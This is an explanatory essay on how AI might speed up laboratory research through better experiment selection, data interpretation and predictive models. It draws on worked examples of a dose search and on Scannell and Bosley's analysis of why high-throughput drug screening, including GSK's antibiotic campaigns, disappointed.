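# Choosing experiments, interpreting data and building predictive models: three ways AI might speed up research

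## Three ways to speed up research besides running more experiments

Experimental researchers learn by trying things. A chemist mixes a compound with a protein and measures whether they bind, and an engineer crashes a prototype car to see how the frame folds. Experiments can take up most of a team's time. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) cites a 1977 study of research and development teams that spent 77% of their time on experiments and their analysis.

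A laboratory can learn faster without running more experiments. It can choose its experiments better, get more out of the results it already has, or build a model that predicts results well enough to make some experiments unnecessary. Artificial intelligence can help with any of these, and a claim that AI "accelerates research" may refer to only one of them. Evidence for one is often not evidence for the others, so it is useful to consider them separately.

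### Candidates, readings and rounds

A research programme usually starts from a set of candidates, such as compounds that might become a drug, doses of one compound, or shapes for a lock. The laboratory puts a candidate through an assay, a standard test that measures, for example, how strongly a molecule binds a protein. In drug research, the assay often runs in a plastic plate with 96, 384 or 1,536 wells, so one plate can hold hundreds of small experiments. A robot dispenses the liquids and a detector reads the signal from each well.

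No reading is exact. Liquid evaporates faster from the outer wells of a plate, and stored compounds degrade as they freeze and thaw, so the same compound gives different readings on different days. This scatter is called noise. The Assay Guidance Manual, an online handbook from the drug company Eli Lilly and the US National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences, limits it by setting a pass mark of 0.4 for a measure called the Z′ factor. To calculate this, the laboratory prepares some wells to give the strongest signal and others to give the weakest. The Z′ factor is the fraction of the gap between the two averages that remains after subtracting three standard deviations on each side. For example, an assay with averages of 100 and 0, and a standard deviation of 10 around each, has a Z′ factor of 0.4 and just passes.

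Even an assay that passes can give imprecise results. *Assay Operations for SAR Support*, an Assay Guidance Manual chapter on running the same assay month after month, describes one reference compound that was tested in 18 runs. Estimates of its potency (the concentration that produces half the full effect) ranged from 4.4 to 22.6 micromolar, a fivefold spread, yet this counts as a stable assay with moderate variation.

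Laboratories run experiments in rounds. A round is a batch of experiments that the laboratory chooses before seeing any of their readings, and it may contain one experiment or a million. The laboratory can then use those readings to plan the next round.

Throughput is the number of experiments a laboratory runs per unit of time or money, and raising it is the default way to speed up research. This takes no insight into the problem being studied, since a robot that fills twice as many wells doubles the throughput of any programme that uses the plates. By the end of the 1990s the pharmaceutical industry had greatly increased its throughput with high-throughput screening, in which robots run one assay on thousands to millions of candidates. According to Loch and colleagues, chemists who had once made and tested perhaps five or ten compounds per round now tested hundreds or thousands.

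### Selection, interpretation and model building

The alternatives to throughput are levers on how much a laboratory learns at a fixed number of experiments.

Experiment selection means deciding which experiment to run next, given what is known, and it produces a list of things to do. Data interpretation means drawing conclusions from existing results without new experiments. It produces claims about the world, such as that a compound is potent or that an effect was an artefact of the plate. Predictive model building means making a model that produces numbers nobody has measured, which people use in place of some experiments.

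This definition of a predictive model is narrower than the usual one, because a model counts only to the extent that a laboratory skips experiments because of it. Nearly every statistical program predicts something, but most of these predictions help someone choose what to test or interpret a reading, rather than replace an experiment.

Writers on the future of AI have arrived at nearly the same split. In a version from 2025, research output depends on throughput, modelling efficiency (how much general insight one draws from a given observation) and exploration quality (how informative the chosen experiments are). Exploration quality is the same as selection, and skill at it is often called research taste. Modelling efficiency covers both interpretation and the ability to build a good model from little data. The scheme includes simulations and predictions as aids to planning, but has no separate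 place for the experiments they make unnecessary, even though laboratories care about which experiments they can cancel.

The same discussion contains a warning that the phrase "sample efficiency" is ambiguous. In ordinary machine learning, it means forming an accurate model from few observations. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and observing the results, it can also mean choosing actions that yield informative observations. A system may be good at one and poor at the other, so calling it "sample-efficient" does not establish whether it would make a good analyst or a good experimenter.

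### Finding one dose among a thousand

A small example illustrates all of these ways to speed up research. Suppose a compound affects cells only above a certain dose. The possible doses are numbered 1 to 1,000, and the laboratory knows that the highest one works. It wants to find the lowest dose that works. For now, assume that each test clearly shows whether a dose works.

If the laboratory has only one round, it must test every dose from 1 to 999, because any dose it leaves out could be the lowest one that works. If it has three rounds, it needs only nine tests in each. In round one it tests 100, 200 and so on up to 900. Suppose 300 does nothing and 400 works. The lowest dose that works is then between 301 and 400, so in round two the laboratory tests 310, 320 and so on up to 390. If 340 does nothing and 350 works, it tests 341 to 349 in round three and might find that 347 is the lowest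 dose that works, after 27 tests in total. With ten rounds, it needs only one test in each. It tries 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keeps halving the range.

No plan can beat these numbers in the worst case. They follow from a theorem that Snir proved in 1985 and that *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing* (Huseynzade, 2025) restates. Searching a sorted list of n entries with p comparisons per round takes exactly ⌈log(n + 1) / log(p + 1)⌉ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is because p comparisons cut the remaining range into p + 1 pieces, and their results show which piece contains the answer. The dose problem has 1,000 possible answers, so n is 999.

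So selection requires fewer tests but more rounds. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a test costs compared with the delay from a round. Loch and colleagues calculate a programme's total cost by adding the cost of its tests to the cost of the delay from its rounds. The table does the same for the dose problem, with all costs given as multiples of the cost of one test.

| Rounds | Tests per round | Total tests | Total cost if a round's delay costs 10 tests | Total cost if a round's delay costs 100 tests |
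|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 | 1,009 | 1,099 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 | 82 | 262 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 | 57 | 327 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 | 65 | 515 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 110 | 1,010 |

Three rounds of testing are best when delay matters little, and two are best when it matters a lot. Testing everything at once takes 999 tests and two rounds take 62, so a single round is best only if avoiding one round of delay is worth more than 937 extra tests. Most of the saving comes from the first chance to look at results before continuing. Loch and colleagues tell managers something similar. Expensive tests favour working in sequence and slow tests favour working in parallel, so a technology that makes tests both cheaper and faster can favour either approach.

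Choosing experiments well also changes how much a laboratory gains from running more of them. A laboratory that can run nine tests a week needs 111 weeks to try all 999 doses, but only three weeks if it chooses its tests well. Doubling its capacity to 18 tests a week shortens the exhaustive plan to 56 weeks, but the selective plan still takes three. Each week's 18 tests divide the remaining range into 19 pieces, so two weeks of testing can distinguish only 19 × 19 = 361 doses. The laboratory would need 31 tests a week to finish in two weeks.

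All this assumes that tests never give wrong answers. If each test is wrong one time in ten, a halving search of ten steps gets every step right only 35% of the time, and a single early mistake confines it to the wrong half of the range. Toxicologists face this problem when they look for the LD50, the dose that kills half of a population. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) uses the LD50 as an example of a search in which the chance of error rises steeply as the tested dose approaches the true one. Repeating each test and taking the majority answer reduces the errors. To keep the whole search's risk of failure below 5%, each of the ten steps may fail at most 0.5% of the time. Running each test seven times would achieve this, but it takes 70 tests instead of 10. Close to the LD50, even repetition stops helping because about half of the population dies and half survives,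 so the sensible goal is a dose close enough to the LD50.

Noise therefore reduces the advantage of running experiments one after another. Loch and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a different model, in which the designer learns less between rounds when tests are imperfect, so large parallel batches become more attractive.

Now leave the list of tests alone and look harder at the readings. A real assay seldom returns on or off. It returns a graded signal, and the laboratory in the example has been throwing that away. Suppose round one in fact gave 0% of the full effect at dose 200, 19% at 300, 81% at 400 and 98% at 500. Read as on or off, with half the full effect as the dividing line, these numbers place the switch somewhere from 301 to 400. Read as points on a curve, they place it much better. The usual curve for such data has four parameters:

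response at dose x = B + (T − B) / (1 + (D/x)^h)

Here B and T are the bottom and top of the curve, h is its steepness, and D is the dose at which the response is halfway between bottom and top. When fitted to the round-one readings, the curve crosses the halfway mark at about 346.4, so 347 is the first dose above it. The laboratory has its answer after nine tests and doesn't need rounds two and three. This answer is less secure than the one from 27 tests. If the reading at 300 had been 29% instead of 19%, the estimate would have fallen to about 335, which would still be good enough for many purposes.

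Altman and Royston (2006) report in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that splitting a graded variable at its median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the data. Without running any extra experiments, a team that keeps the original numbers can therefore learn as much from about 200 patients as a team that sorts the numbers into "high" and "low" learns from 300.

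The choice of curve matters too. The Assay Guidance Manual's chapter describes a compound for which the unrestricted fit put the top of the curve at 128% of full activity, which makes no sense for a binding assay. Refitting the same data with the top fixed at 100% reduced the fitting error from 58% to 22% of the estimate and more than doubled the estimate itself.

A predictive model would estimate the switching dose before the laboratory ran any tests. Suppose chemists have already found this dose for several hundred related compounds. They fit a model that predicts the dose from a compound's chemical structure, and for the new compound it predicts 347. The laboratory can check this with two tests, one at 346, which should do nothing, and one at 347, which should work. If both come out as expected, the laboratory has found the dose with two tests instead of ten. If both doses work, or neither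 does, the prediction was wrong, but the laboratory knows whether to search lower or higher. If the model has been right often enough, the laboratory may skip even these two tests.

This saving doesn't count the experiments used to build the model. If the earlier chemists needed ten tests for each of 500 compounds, the model was built from 5,000 experiments. At eight tests saved per new compound, it would take 625 new compounds to make up for them, unless the earlier tests had already been done for another purpose.

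### Telling which lever produced a gain

Real projects combine several of these ways of speeding up research. If a laboratory adopts an AI tool and reaches its goal with half the usual number of experiments, the reduction could come from choosing better experiments, interpreting the data better, building better predictive models, or some combination of the three.

Three tests can show where an AI tool's gain comes from. In the first, the laboratory runs the same experiments it would have run without the tool. If the gain disappears, it came from choosing experiments. In the second, the tool and the analysts who previously did the job interpret the same finished results. If the tool still does better, the gain comes from interpretation. In the third, people act on the tool's prediction without first taking a measurement. If the prediction proves correct, the gain comes from model building.

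Holding the list of experiments fixed differs from holding the data fixed when the measurement itself improves. A cleaner assay gives better results from the same list of experiments, but its advantage disappears if both sides of a comparison have to work from the old data. A faster robot increases throughput by finishing the same list sooner. Neither gain comes from choosing experiments, interpreting data or building predictive models.

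A surrogate model is a fast statistical model that a laboratory fits to its results so far and uses to pick the next experiment, as in Bayesian optimisation. Although it makes predictions, it is a selection tool, because it would offer no gain if the list of experiments were fixed in advance. The laboratory also doesn't record the surrogate's forecasts as findings, and uses each one only until it has the real measurement. If the laboratory published forecasts for candidates it never tested, the surrogate would become a replacement for experiments.

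Using a program trained on old screens to choose compounds for a new one is selection, even though the program learns from old data. Suppose a company trains a program on the records of fifty past screens to recognise compounds that tend to score well, then has it pick 10,000 compounds out of a million for the next screen. The company gains a better list for the new screen, and would gain nothing if the list were already fixed. This is still selection if the company simply has no result for the other 990,000 compounds. But if it enters them in its database as inactive and later chemists build on that entry, the program has replaced 990,000 experiments, and someone should check how often it was wrong.

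Protein crystals are the hardest case. To find a protein's shape, crystallographers grow a crystal of it and record how the crystal scatters X-rays. Reconstructing the shape requires the amplitude and phase of each scattered wave, but the experiment measures only the amplitudes. This is called the "phase problem" (explained in *Predicted models and CCP4*). Crystallographers can recover the phases through extra experimental work, which tends to be expensive and laborious, or they can take a known structure that resembles the new one, place it in the crystal by computer, and calculate starting phases from it. A structure predicted by a program can be used instead of a known one. Keegan, Simpkin and Rigden (2024) tried this in *The success rate of processed predicted models in molecular replacement*, using 406 sets of crystal data whose phases other laboratories had obtained by experiment. With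 models from AlphaFold2, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, 86% of the sets were solved straightforwardly. After further computational methods, only 3% remained unsolved.

Whether this use of structure prediction counts as interpreting data or replacing an experiment depends on which experiment is meant. For the diffraction measurement, it is interpretation, because Keegan and colleagues worked on existing diffraction data and the gain survived. The final structure still depends on the crystal data. *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* treats predictions as hypotheses about the structure, and crystallographers make new ones as the crystal data fill in. For experimental phasing, the same prediction replaces the experiment, and the gain survives its removal.

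Simulations need the same care. A simulated car crash costs little once somebody has built the program, while Loch and colleagues put the cost of a physical prototype for crash testing at hundreds of thousands of dollars. If a manufacturer approves a frame based on the simulation without ever crashing a real one, the simulation has replaced an experiment. More often, engineers use simulation for selection, simulating many designs and crashing only the few that look best.

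Which of these uses is reasonable depends on how accurate the simulation is. Loch and colleagues give an imperfect test a fidelity f, from 0 for a coin toss to 1 for a test that never errs, so the chance of a correct signal is (1 + f)/2. At a fidelity of 0.8, the simulation is right nine times out of ten. If exactly one design in a thousand is the best, about 101 designs will get a favourable signal, nearly all of them wrongly, and each of the 101 has only a 0.9% chance of being the best. Such a simulation is excellent for deciding what to build next but useless for making the final choice.

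The same reasoning applies to published trials of AI tools. If a system both chooses the experiments and analyses the results, comparing it with human scientists measures only the combined effect. To separate the two effects, the experimenters would have to add an arm in which humans analyse the system's experiments, or the system analyses the humans' experiments.

### What each lever depends on

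The dose search went quickly because the doses come in an order. A blank result at 300 also rules out every dose below 300, so one test can eliminate hundreds of doses. Most of that advantage disappears without the order. Suppose the 1,000 candidates are unrelated compounds, exactly one of which works, and testing one reveals nothing about the others. Brânzei, Paparas and Recker (2020), in *Searching, Sorting, and Cake Cutting in Rounds*, calculated how many tests each kind of search needs. Searching an ordered list of n items in k rounds takes on the order of k·n^(1/k) tests. For an unordered list the average is close to n(k + 1)/(2k), which for 1,000 compounds means 1,000 tests in one round, 667 in three and 550 in ten. No number of rounds brings the average much below 500. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, "nothing is better than exhaustive search" for this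 kind of problem, which is known in machine learning as the needle in a haystack.

Loch and colleagues' formula for the best batches leads to the same conclusion when costs are compared. In their basic model, a test shows only whether that one candidate is the right one. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely candidates and each round's delay costs as much as 100 tests. The best plan is then to test 400 candidates, then 300, then 200, then the last 100, stopping once a round finds the right one. This costs as much as 850 tests on average, compared with 1,100 for testing everything at once. In the ordered dose problem, with the same prices, selection reduced the cost from 1,099 to 262.

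Most real problems fall between a sorted list and a haystack. Similar molecules, for example, often behave alike, but not always. Suppose the compound in the dose example works only from dose 347 to dose 356. Halving the range doesn't help at first, because a test that shows no effect doesn't tell the laboratory whether to go up or down. The laboratory has to test every tenth dose, up to 100 tests, until one falls within the working range. Halving then finds both edges of that range in a few more tests.

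Selection can also go wrong by assuming structure that is not there. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* describes one case where halving finds a dividing line among a million points with about 20 labels, and another where selection fails. In the second, molecules are lined up along one property, with 45% of them in a group at each end and 5% in each of two small groups between. A first random sample probably comes from the two ends. The program draws its dividing line between them, the line falls in one of the small groups, and each later test goes to that group because the program's predictions are least certain there. The program never tests the other small group, so it settles on a line that misclassifies 5% of molecules when a line with 2.5% was available, and more tests of the same kind would never reveal the mistake. Some methods avoid this by continuing to consider every dividing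 line that still fits the data, but where even the best line makes many errors, the exponential saving in labels shrinks to a constant factor.

Interpretation cannot recover an answer that the data do not contain. If the laboratory had tested only doses from 500 to 900, every reading would have been near 100%, and even a skilled analyst could not have located the halfway point, because an infinite number of curves pass through those readings. The Assay Guidance Manual requires at least one tested dose on each side of the reported value; otherwise the analyst should give only a bound, here "less than 500". The remedy is to choose better doses, since two readings on the slope of a curve can be more useful for locating its midpoint than nine on the plateau. To that extent, interpretation depends on the earlier selection of experiments.

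A predictive model needs past data that bear on the new case. The imaginary model that predicted a dose of 347 had learned from related compounds. For a compound from a different chemical family, it would still have produced a number, perhaps just as precise but with far less evidence to support it. Keegan and colleagues found something similar with proteins. The difficult cases were disproportionately those with few relatives in the sequence databases, which provide much of AlphaFold2's information about shape. For one such protein, they compared two programs built on the same trained network. ColabFold had found hardly any related sequences and produced a poor model. The original AlphaFold2 could also use four experimentally determined structures of related proteins, and its model was far better.

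## Why mass screening for drugs disappointed

The drug industry has already tried to speed up research by raising throughput. Its chemists adopted combinatorial chemistry, which joins building blocks in every possible combination, so three positions with 20 options each give 8,000 compounds. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, cite estimates that this raised the number of drug-like compounds one chemist could make in a year perhaps 800-fold during the 1980s and 1990s. High-throughput screening has cut the cost of testing a collection of compounds against a protein tenfold since the mid-1990s. Other tools improved even more: DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster, and calculating a protein's structure from X-ray data now takes less than a thousandth of the labour it took 50 years earlier.

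Meanwhile, the inflation-adjusted cost of each new drug doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, a nearly hundredfold increase. Jack Scannell, a former investment analyst, and his co-authors named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law about the steady improvement of computer chips. In a 2026 interview with Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he said that the number of new drugs per billion dollars had stopped falling and had been roughly flat since 2010.

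Most of the cost of developing drugs comes from failures. A company pays for trials of every candidate it tests in people, and about 90% of those candidates fail. Candidates are also more likely to fail in trials than they were in the 1970s. Cheaper screening saves little if the same proportion of the candidates entering trials are bad. The puzzle is why screening so many more compounds didn't give companies better candidates to choose from.

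### A model of how companies choose candidates

Scannell and Bosley model drug research as a series of decisions about which candidates to keep. In the simplest version, each candidate has a test score, such as how strongly it binds a protein, and a true value, which is how well it would do by the final standard, such as approval by a regulator. Both follow a bell curve and are measured in standard deviations from the average candidate, so a score of 2 is two standard deviations above average.

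The test's predictive validity is the correlation between scores and true values across all candidates. At a correlation of 1, the test ranks candidates exactly as the final standard would, and at 0, choosing candidates by their scores is no better than choosing at random.

The model has a threshold for each number. The laboratory keeps a candidate if its score reaches y, and the candidate is truly good if its true value reaches r. The model then gives the share of kept candidates that are truly good:

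share truly good = P(score ≥ y and true value ≥ r) / P(score ≥ y)

The numerator is the fraction of all candidates that are good and pass the test. The denominator is the fraction of all candidates that pass. Statisticians call this ratio the positive predictive value.

Testing more candidates lets a laboratory set a higher score threshold. If it wants one candidate and can test 100, it will keep the top 1%, which means a threshold of about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. If it can test 1,000, it can keep only the top 0.1%, and the threshold rises to about 3.1. How much this helps depends on the correlation.

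Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is truly good, so the true value needed to qualify, r, is 3.09. The laboratory tests 10,000 candidates and keeps one, so its score threshold is 3.72, and candidates above it score 3.96 on average. Among candidates with a given score, the average true value is the correlation times the score, and the standard deviation around that average is √(1 − correlation²). At a correlation of 0.4, a candidate that scores 3.96 has an expected true value of only 1.58. To be truly good, it must exceed that value by 1.64 of these standard deviations, which happens about 5% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5, the expected true value is 1.98 and the chance is about 10%.

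Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022) report the same two percentages in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*. They also calculate that getting from 5% to 10% with the weaker test would require testing about 40 times as many candidates.

If a laboratory always picks the candidate with the highest score, the expected true value of its pick is the expected highest score among the N candidates tested, multiplied by the correlation between score and true value. Testing more candidates raises the expected highest score only slowly, because candidates far out on a bell curve are rare.

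| Candidates tested | Expected highest score | True value of the pick at correlation 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

If a test's correlation with true value is 0.4, screening 10,000 candidates instead of 1,000 raises the true value of the pick from 1.30 to 1.54. Screening only 1,000 with a correlation of 0.5 gives 1.62. The weaker test would need about 23,000 candidates to match that.

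Across much of the range Scannell and Bosley examined, changing the correlation by 0.1 has more effect than changing throughput tenfold. They often got similar results when they repeated the analysis with distributions other than the bell curve. Higher throughput helps a lot when the correlation is already high and good candidates are very rare, but when the correlation is very low, even testing thousands of times more candidates achieves little.

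This result is surprising because a difference of 0.1 in correlation sounds small. Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people who work with these tests would consider it too small to distinguish from experimental noise, while everyone notices a tenfold increase in throughput. Throughput is also easier to report, because a manager can count the compounds screened but can at best make an educated guess at the correlation.

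A company can't easily make up for a weak test by adding more weak tests. Scannell and Bosley compare several sequences of tests in a case where one candidate in ten is truly good and each test, taken alone, passes one candidate in ten. A single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the candidates' true quality finds about 71% of the good ones. Two tests in a row find about 30% if all the correlations, including the one between the tests, are 0.7. Three tests find about 14% if the correlations are all 0.6. The candidates that pass the single test are also more likely to be good than those that pass either series.

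### What a weak test means for each lever

Choosing experiments well can make up for a weak test only in the way that higher throughput does, by finding compounds with higher scores. Suppose an algorithm could find the best scorer among a million compounds after testing only 1,000 of them. If scores had a correlation of 0.4 with true value, the expected true value of the pick would rise from 1.30, for the best scorer of 1,000 random compounds, to 1.95. That is a large gain, but the laboratory could get almost the same one by testing 1,000 random compounds with a test whose correlation was 0.6. If the correlation were zero, the algorithm's pick would be no better than a random compound.

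Even this may be too generous, because the bell-curve model assumes that the correlation holds even at the highest scores. In the interview with Lubroth, Scannell said that when companies began to search for drugs against single proteins, they first optimised compounds for potency and ended up with ones that were very poor in other important ways. By the time these compounds reached more realistic tests, chemists could no longer fix these problems. The more a laboratory optimises for one score, the more likely it is to select compounds for which that score is no longer a useful guide.

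However, experiment selection also includes deciding which test to run, such as testing 200 compounds in infected mice instead of 200,000 against an isolated protein. Scannell and Bosley suspect that experienced scientists often have a good sense of which tests are valid but give it too little weight against cost and convenience. They recommend following that judgement even if it means screening ten times fewer candidates. This judgement is a form of research taste, and none of the calculations above are evidence against relying on it. Inventing a better test doesn't fall under any of the levers.

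Better interpretation helps only if the data contain unused information about the outcome. When scores have a correlation of 0.4 with true value, candidates with identical scores still differ widely in true value, and no analysis of the scores alone can separate them. An analyst can remove noise, however. Suppose a test would have a correlation of 0.4 if its readings were exact, but half of the variation in the actual readings is random error. The correlation then falls to 0.4 × √0.5, or about 0.28. Better statistics or repeated readings could bring it back towards 0.4 but not beyond.

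Analysts can do more if they examine how tests were run as well as the scores. By 2007, researchers had found some evidence of benefit in animals for at least 883 stroke drugs. They had tested 97 of these in people, and only two clearly worked. For tirilazad, one of the failures, the median delay between the stroke and the first dose was ten minutes across 19 published animal studies, but five hours in the human trials. Scannell and colleagues use this as an example of a test that doesn't match how doctors would use the drug. Anyone could have noticed the mismatch without a new experiment, by comparing the animal protocols with the plan for the trial. Better interpretation would have helped by warning the company against the trial, but it wouldn't have given the company a drug that worked.

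A predictive model has the same limitation if it is trained only on the weak test's results. Suppose a model predicts the test's scores with a correlation of 0.8 and has no other information about the compounds. Its correlation with true value is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, lower than the test's own 0.4. The model can still be useful because it is cheap to run. If the laboratory runs it on a million compounds and picks the one with the highest prediction, that compound's expected true value is 0.32 × 4.86 = 1.56, about what the test itself would achieve with 10,000 compounds. The model saves many experiments but barely changes the quality of the result. Scannell told Lubroth that AI trained on data from unrealistic tests just produces wrong answers faster.

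*Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* (Bender and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between finding a ligand, which is a molecule that binds a target, and finding a drug, which must also reach the right tissue, be safe and help patients. Shaywitz, one of Bender's co-authors, notes in *AI in Drug R&D* (2026) that databases hold more than a million known active ligands, but only thousands of drugs are on the market. He says that much AI work concentrates on ligands because ligand data are plentiful, and that evidence of clinically relevant impact remains disappointingly limited. Calculations by Bender and colleagues suggest that the most valuable improvement would be a higher success rate in clinical trials, especially around phase II, when companies typically first test whether a drug works in patients.

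To do better than the existing test, a model needs information that the test lacks. Scannell and Bosley's work on second tests shows why. Suppose the first test has a correlation of 0.5 with true value, so a candidate that scores 2 has an expected true value of 1.0. The candidate then scores 2 on a second, equally valid test. Its expected true value rises to 1.6 if the two tests make mostly different errors, with a correlation of 0.25 between them, but only to 1.05 if that correlation is 0.9.

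A redundant second test can even make the decision worse. If its correlation is 0.9 with the first test but only 0.2 with true value, the expected value falls to 0.74. This could happen if both tests give high scores to sticky compounds, which cling to almost any protein, and the second test measures little else. A high score on the second test is then a sign that the first score was high because of stickiness. A laboratory that keeps only compounds with high scores on both tests therefore favours the sticky ones, even though the agreement between the tests looks like confirmation.

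Human genetics can provide information that a laboratory test may lack. According to Scannell and colleagues, projects are roughly twice as likely to succeed if human genetic evidence supports the target. Scannell also gave Lubroth an example from Etheros, a company Scannell co-founded. Its compounds had shown benefits in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies of different brain and nerve injuries in macaques, rats, mice and pigs. He argued that each model was probably wrong about people, but for different reasons, so their agreement was stronger evidence than 12 similar studies would be. He has a financial interest in that conclusion, but his reasoning matches the calculation above.

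### What companies put into the screens

It would be easy to conclude that weak tests explain why mass screening disappointed. But the model can't establish this, because Scannell and Bosley deliberately leave out the quality of the starting candidates. In their equations, the ratio of good to bad candidates after a test is

(good candidates / bad candidates at the start) × (share of good ones that pass / share of bad ones that pass)

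The test affects only the second bracket. If the collection contains no good candidates, the result is zero no matter how valid the test is. Scannell and Bosley say the starting ratio is important but set it aside because others have already written a great deal about it.

A small difference in the starting candidates can matter as much as a small difference in the test. In the table, raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 with 1,000 candidates improved the expected pick by 0.32 standard deviations. If the company had filled its collection with compounds whose true values averaged half a standard deviation lower, with the same spread, the expected pick would have been 0.5 standard deviations worse. Deciding which compounds to make and test is experiment selection, so poor selection may partly explain why mass screening disappointed.

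The search for new antibiotics helps tell the two explanations apart. Scientists sequenced the first complete bacterial genome in 1995, which allowed companies to search all of a bacterium's genes for new targets. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne, Gwynn and colleagues, 2007) describes how GlaxoSmithKline evaluated more than 300 genes and ran 70 high-throughput screening campaigns over seven years. Some accounts give the number of screens as 67 because they leave out three that tested compounds on whole bacterial cells instead of single targets, according to *A new business model*, a report on a workshop about antibiotic development.

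GSK ran up to 500,000 compounds through each of the 67 screens, so it may have taken more than 30 million readings. The screens produced 16 hits and five leads, which are compounds promising enough for chemists to start improving. None became a broad-spectrum antibiotic worth testing in people. Five leads from 70 screens is a success rate of 7%. Vallance (2014), then head of drug research at GSK, compared this with an industry average of 80% across all disease areas. Pfizer did no better, with four leads from 62 screens. Across the industry, 34 companies ran more than 125 screens on 60 antibacterial targets without finding a credible drug candidate.

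For other diseases, mass screening usually found leads, and a weak test can explain why those leads later failed in patients. Most antibiotic screens failed much earlier, without finding a single usable lead.

Scannell and colleagues blame the tests. GSK mostly screened compounds against isolated bacterial proteins, but a drug has to get into a living bacterium, whose membranes keep many compounds out and whose pumps expel others. Some of the genes that bacteria need to survive in a laboratory dish may also matter less inside a patient. Shaw, a speaker at a National Academies workshop, said that screens for activity against an enzyme and against bacteria too often give conflicting results.

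They contrast GSK's effort with that of Gerhard Domagk, who found the first sulfa drug in the early 1930s after testing probably no more than several hundred dyes. Domagk tested on infected mice as well as bacterial cultures, and in 1932 he found a dye that protected mice but had no effect on bacteria in a dish. The dye works only after the body converts it into its active form, so a screen against an isolated protein would probably have missed it. Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds on a test with a correlation of 0.8 is more likely to work than the best of ten million on a test with a correlation of 0.2. By the simpler method above, the two compounds have expected true values of 2.20 and 1.06. These correlations are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for Domagk's mice or GSK's screens.

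Others blame the compounds. According to Silver (2023), in *Challenges in Novel Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, company collections favour chemical properties that antibacterial drugs don't usually have. Combinatorial chemistry didn't solve this. Shaw said that the new libraries had produced no significant new antibacterial leads because they were usually designed for other disease areas. An 800-fold increase in output helps much less if the extra compounds are the wrong kind. Compounds built from the same few blocks also tend to resemble one another, so 8,000 of them may offer far fewer than 8,000 independent chances of success.

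Pompliano (2007), who had worked on the GSK study and was by then at Merck, too did not see the choice of target as the problem. In the talk *Antibacterial discovery: It's not about the target*, Pompliano said that finding suitable leads for any new target had been extremely difficult.

Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk's chemistry was limited too, so poor compounds can't be the whole explanation. This counts against the view that a large and varied collection is essential, but a small collection can still be a good one. Domagk is also famous because the search succeeded, and comparing a celebrated success with the whole record of a later programme makes the older method look better than it probably was. Domagk's goal was easier as well, since he wanted a drug against streptococci rather than against a broad range of bacteria.

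Scannell and colleagues answer this last objection by pointing to the 1940s to 1960s, when companies found many broad-spectrum antibiotics using tests similar to Domagk's. However, most of those antibiotics came from soil bacteria called actinomycetes, which make antibiotics naturally (Lewis, 2013, *Platforms for Antibiotic Discovery*). The companies therefore had both a more realistic test and a much richer source of candidates, and we can't tell from their success which mattered more.

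Pfizer used a mixture of whole-cell and enzyme screens, whereas GSK's were almost all on isolated targets. If the type of test were the main problem, Pfizer should have done noticeably better, but its success rate was 6.5% against GSK's 7%. This is weak evidence, because the two companies found only nine leads between them, and a lead from a whole-cell screen may be worth more than one from an enzyme screen. Still, it suggests that realistic tests alone wouldn't have made these collections productive. Testing on living bacteria rules out compounds that can't get into the cells, but the collection still has to contain some that can.

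Since then, many antibiotic researchers have gone back to screening on live bacteria, now at very high throughput and with early information about how each compound works. Scannell and colleagues welcome this as a way to combine quality with quantity. It addresses the weakness of the test, but companies still have to decide which compounds to test.

### Other explanations for the decline

Antibiotics are only one part of the industry, and a hundredfold rise in costs over 60 years probably has several causes. A common explanation is that researchers found the easy drugs first. Dattani and Trefethen discuss a version of this in the magazine *Works in Progress*, where Trefethen says that rich countries have already solved some of their worst health problems with antibiotics, childhood vaccines and statins, and that further progress is fiddly and difficult.

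Scannell and Bosley object that people who blame a lack of low-hanging fruit seldom define what makes a drug easy to find and may underestimate how hard the early discoveries were. The explanation can also be circular. On the podcast Beginner's Mind, Scannell said that someone who measures the height of the fruit only by how fast people pick it will always blame a slowdown on the lack of low-hanging fruit.

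For antibiotics, some evidence avoids this circularity. Lewis reports that searching natural products became impractical because new classes of antibiotic were so hard to find among the many known compounds. Shaw describes the same problem with newer tools, as many laboratories independently discovered actinonin. Repeatedly finding the same compounds is a sign that a source is running out, and researchers can observe it without counting drug approvals.

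Scannell's own theory is that drug research is running out of good tests. A test that predicts well leads to drugs that work, and those drugs reduce the need for further research on the disease. For example, tests of stomach acid secretion led to safe and effective ulcer drugs, so companies had little reason to keep using the tests. Poor tests don't produce cures, so researchers continue to use them for diseases such as Alzheimer's and many cancers. The average validity of the tests in use therefore falls even if no individual test gets worse.

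Another explanation is that new drugs have to compete with better old ones. Scannell calls this the "better than the Beatles" problem, since a new song would struggle to sell if everyone could play the Beatles' back catalogue for almost nothing. Scannell and Bosley argue that good existing drugs make undiscovered ones less valuable but no harder to discover. That is true of a given molecule, but in their own model a higher standard can make the search harder, because fewer candidates are good enough to meet it. In the earlier example, with 10,000 candidates and a correlation of 0.4, the chosen candidate had a 5% chance of being good when one in 1,000 met the standard. If one in 100 met a lower standard, the chance would be about 21%. To reach 21% under the higher standard, the correlation would have to rise to about 0.62.

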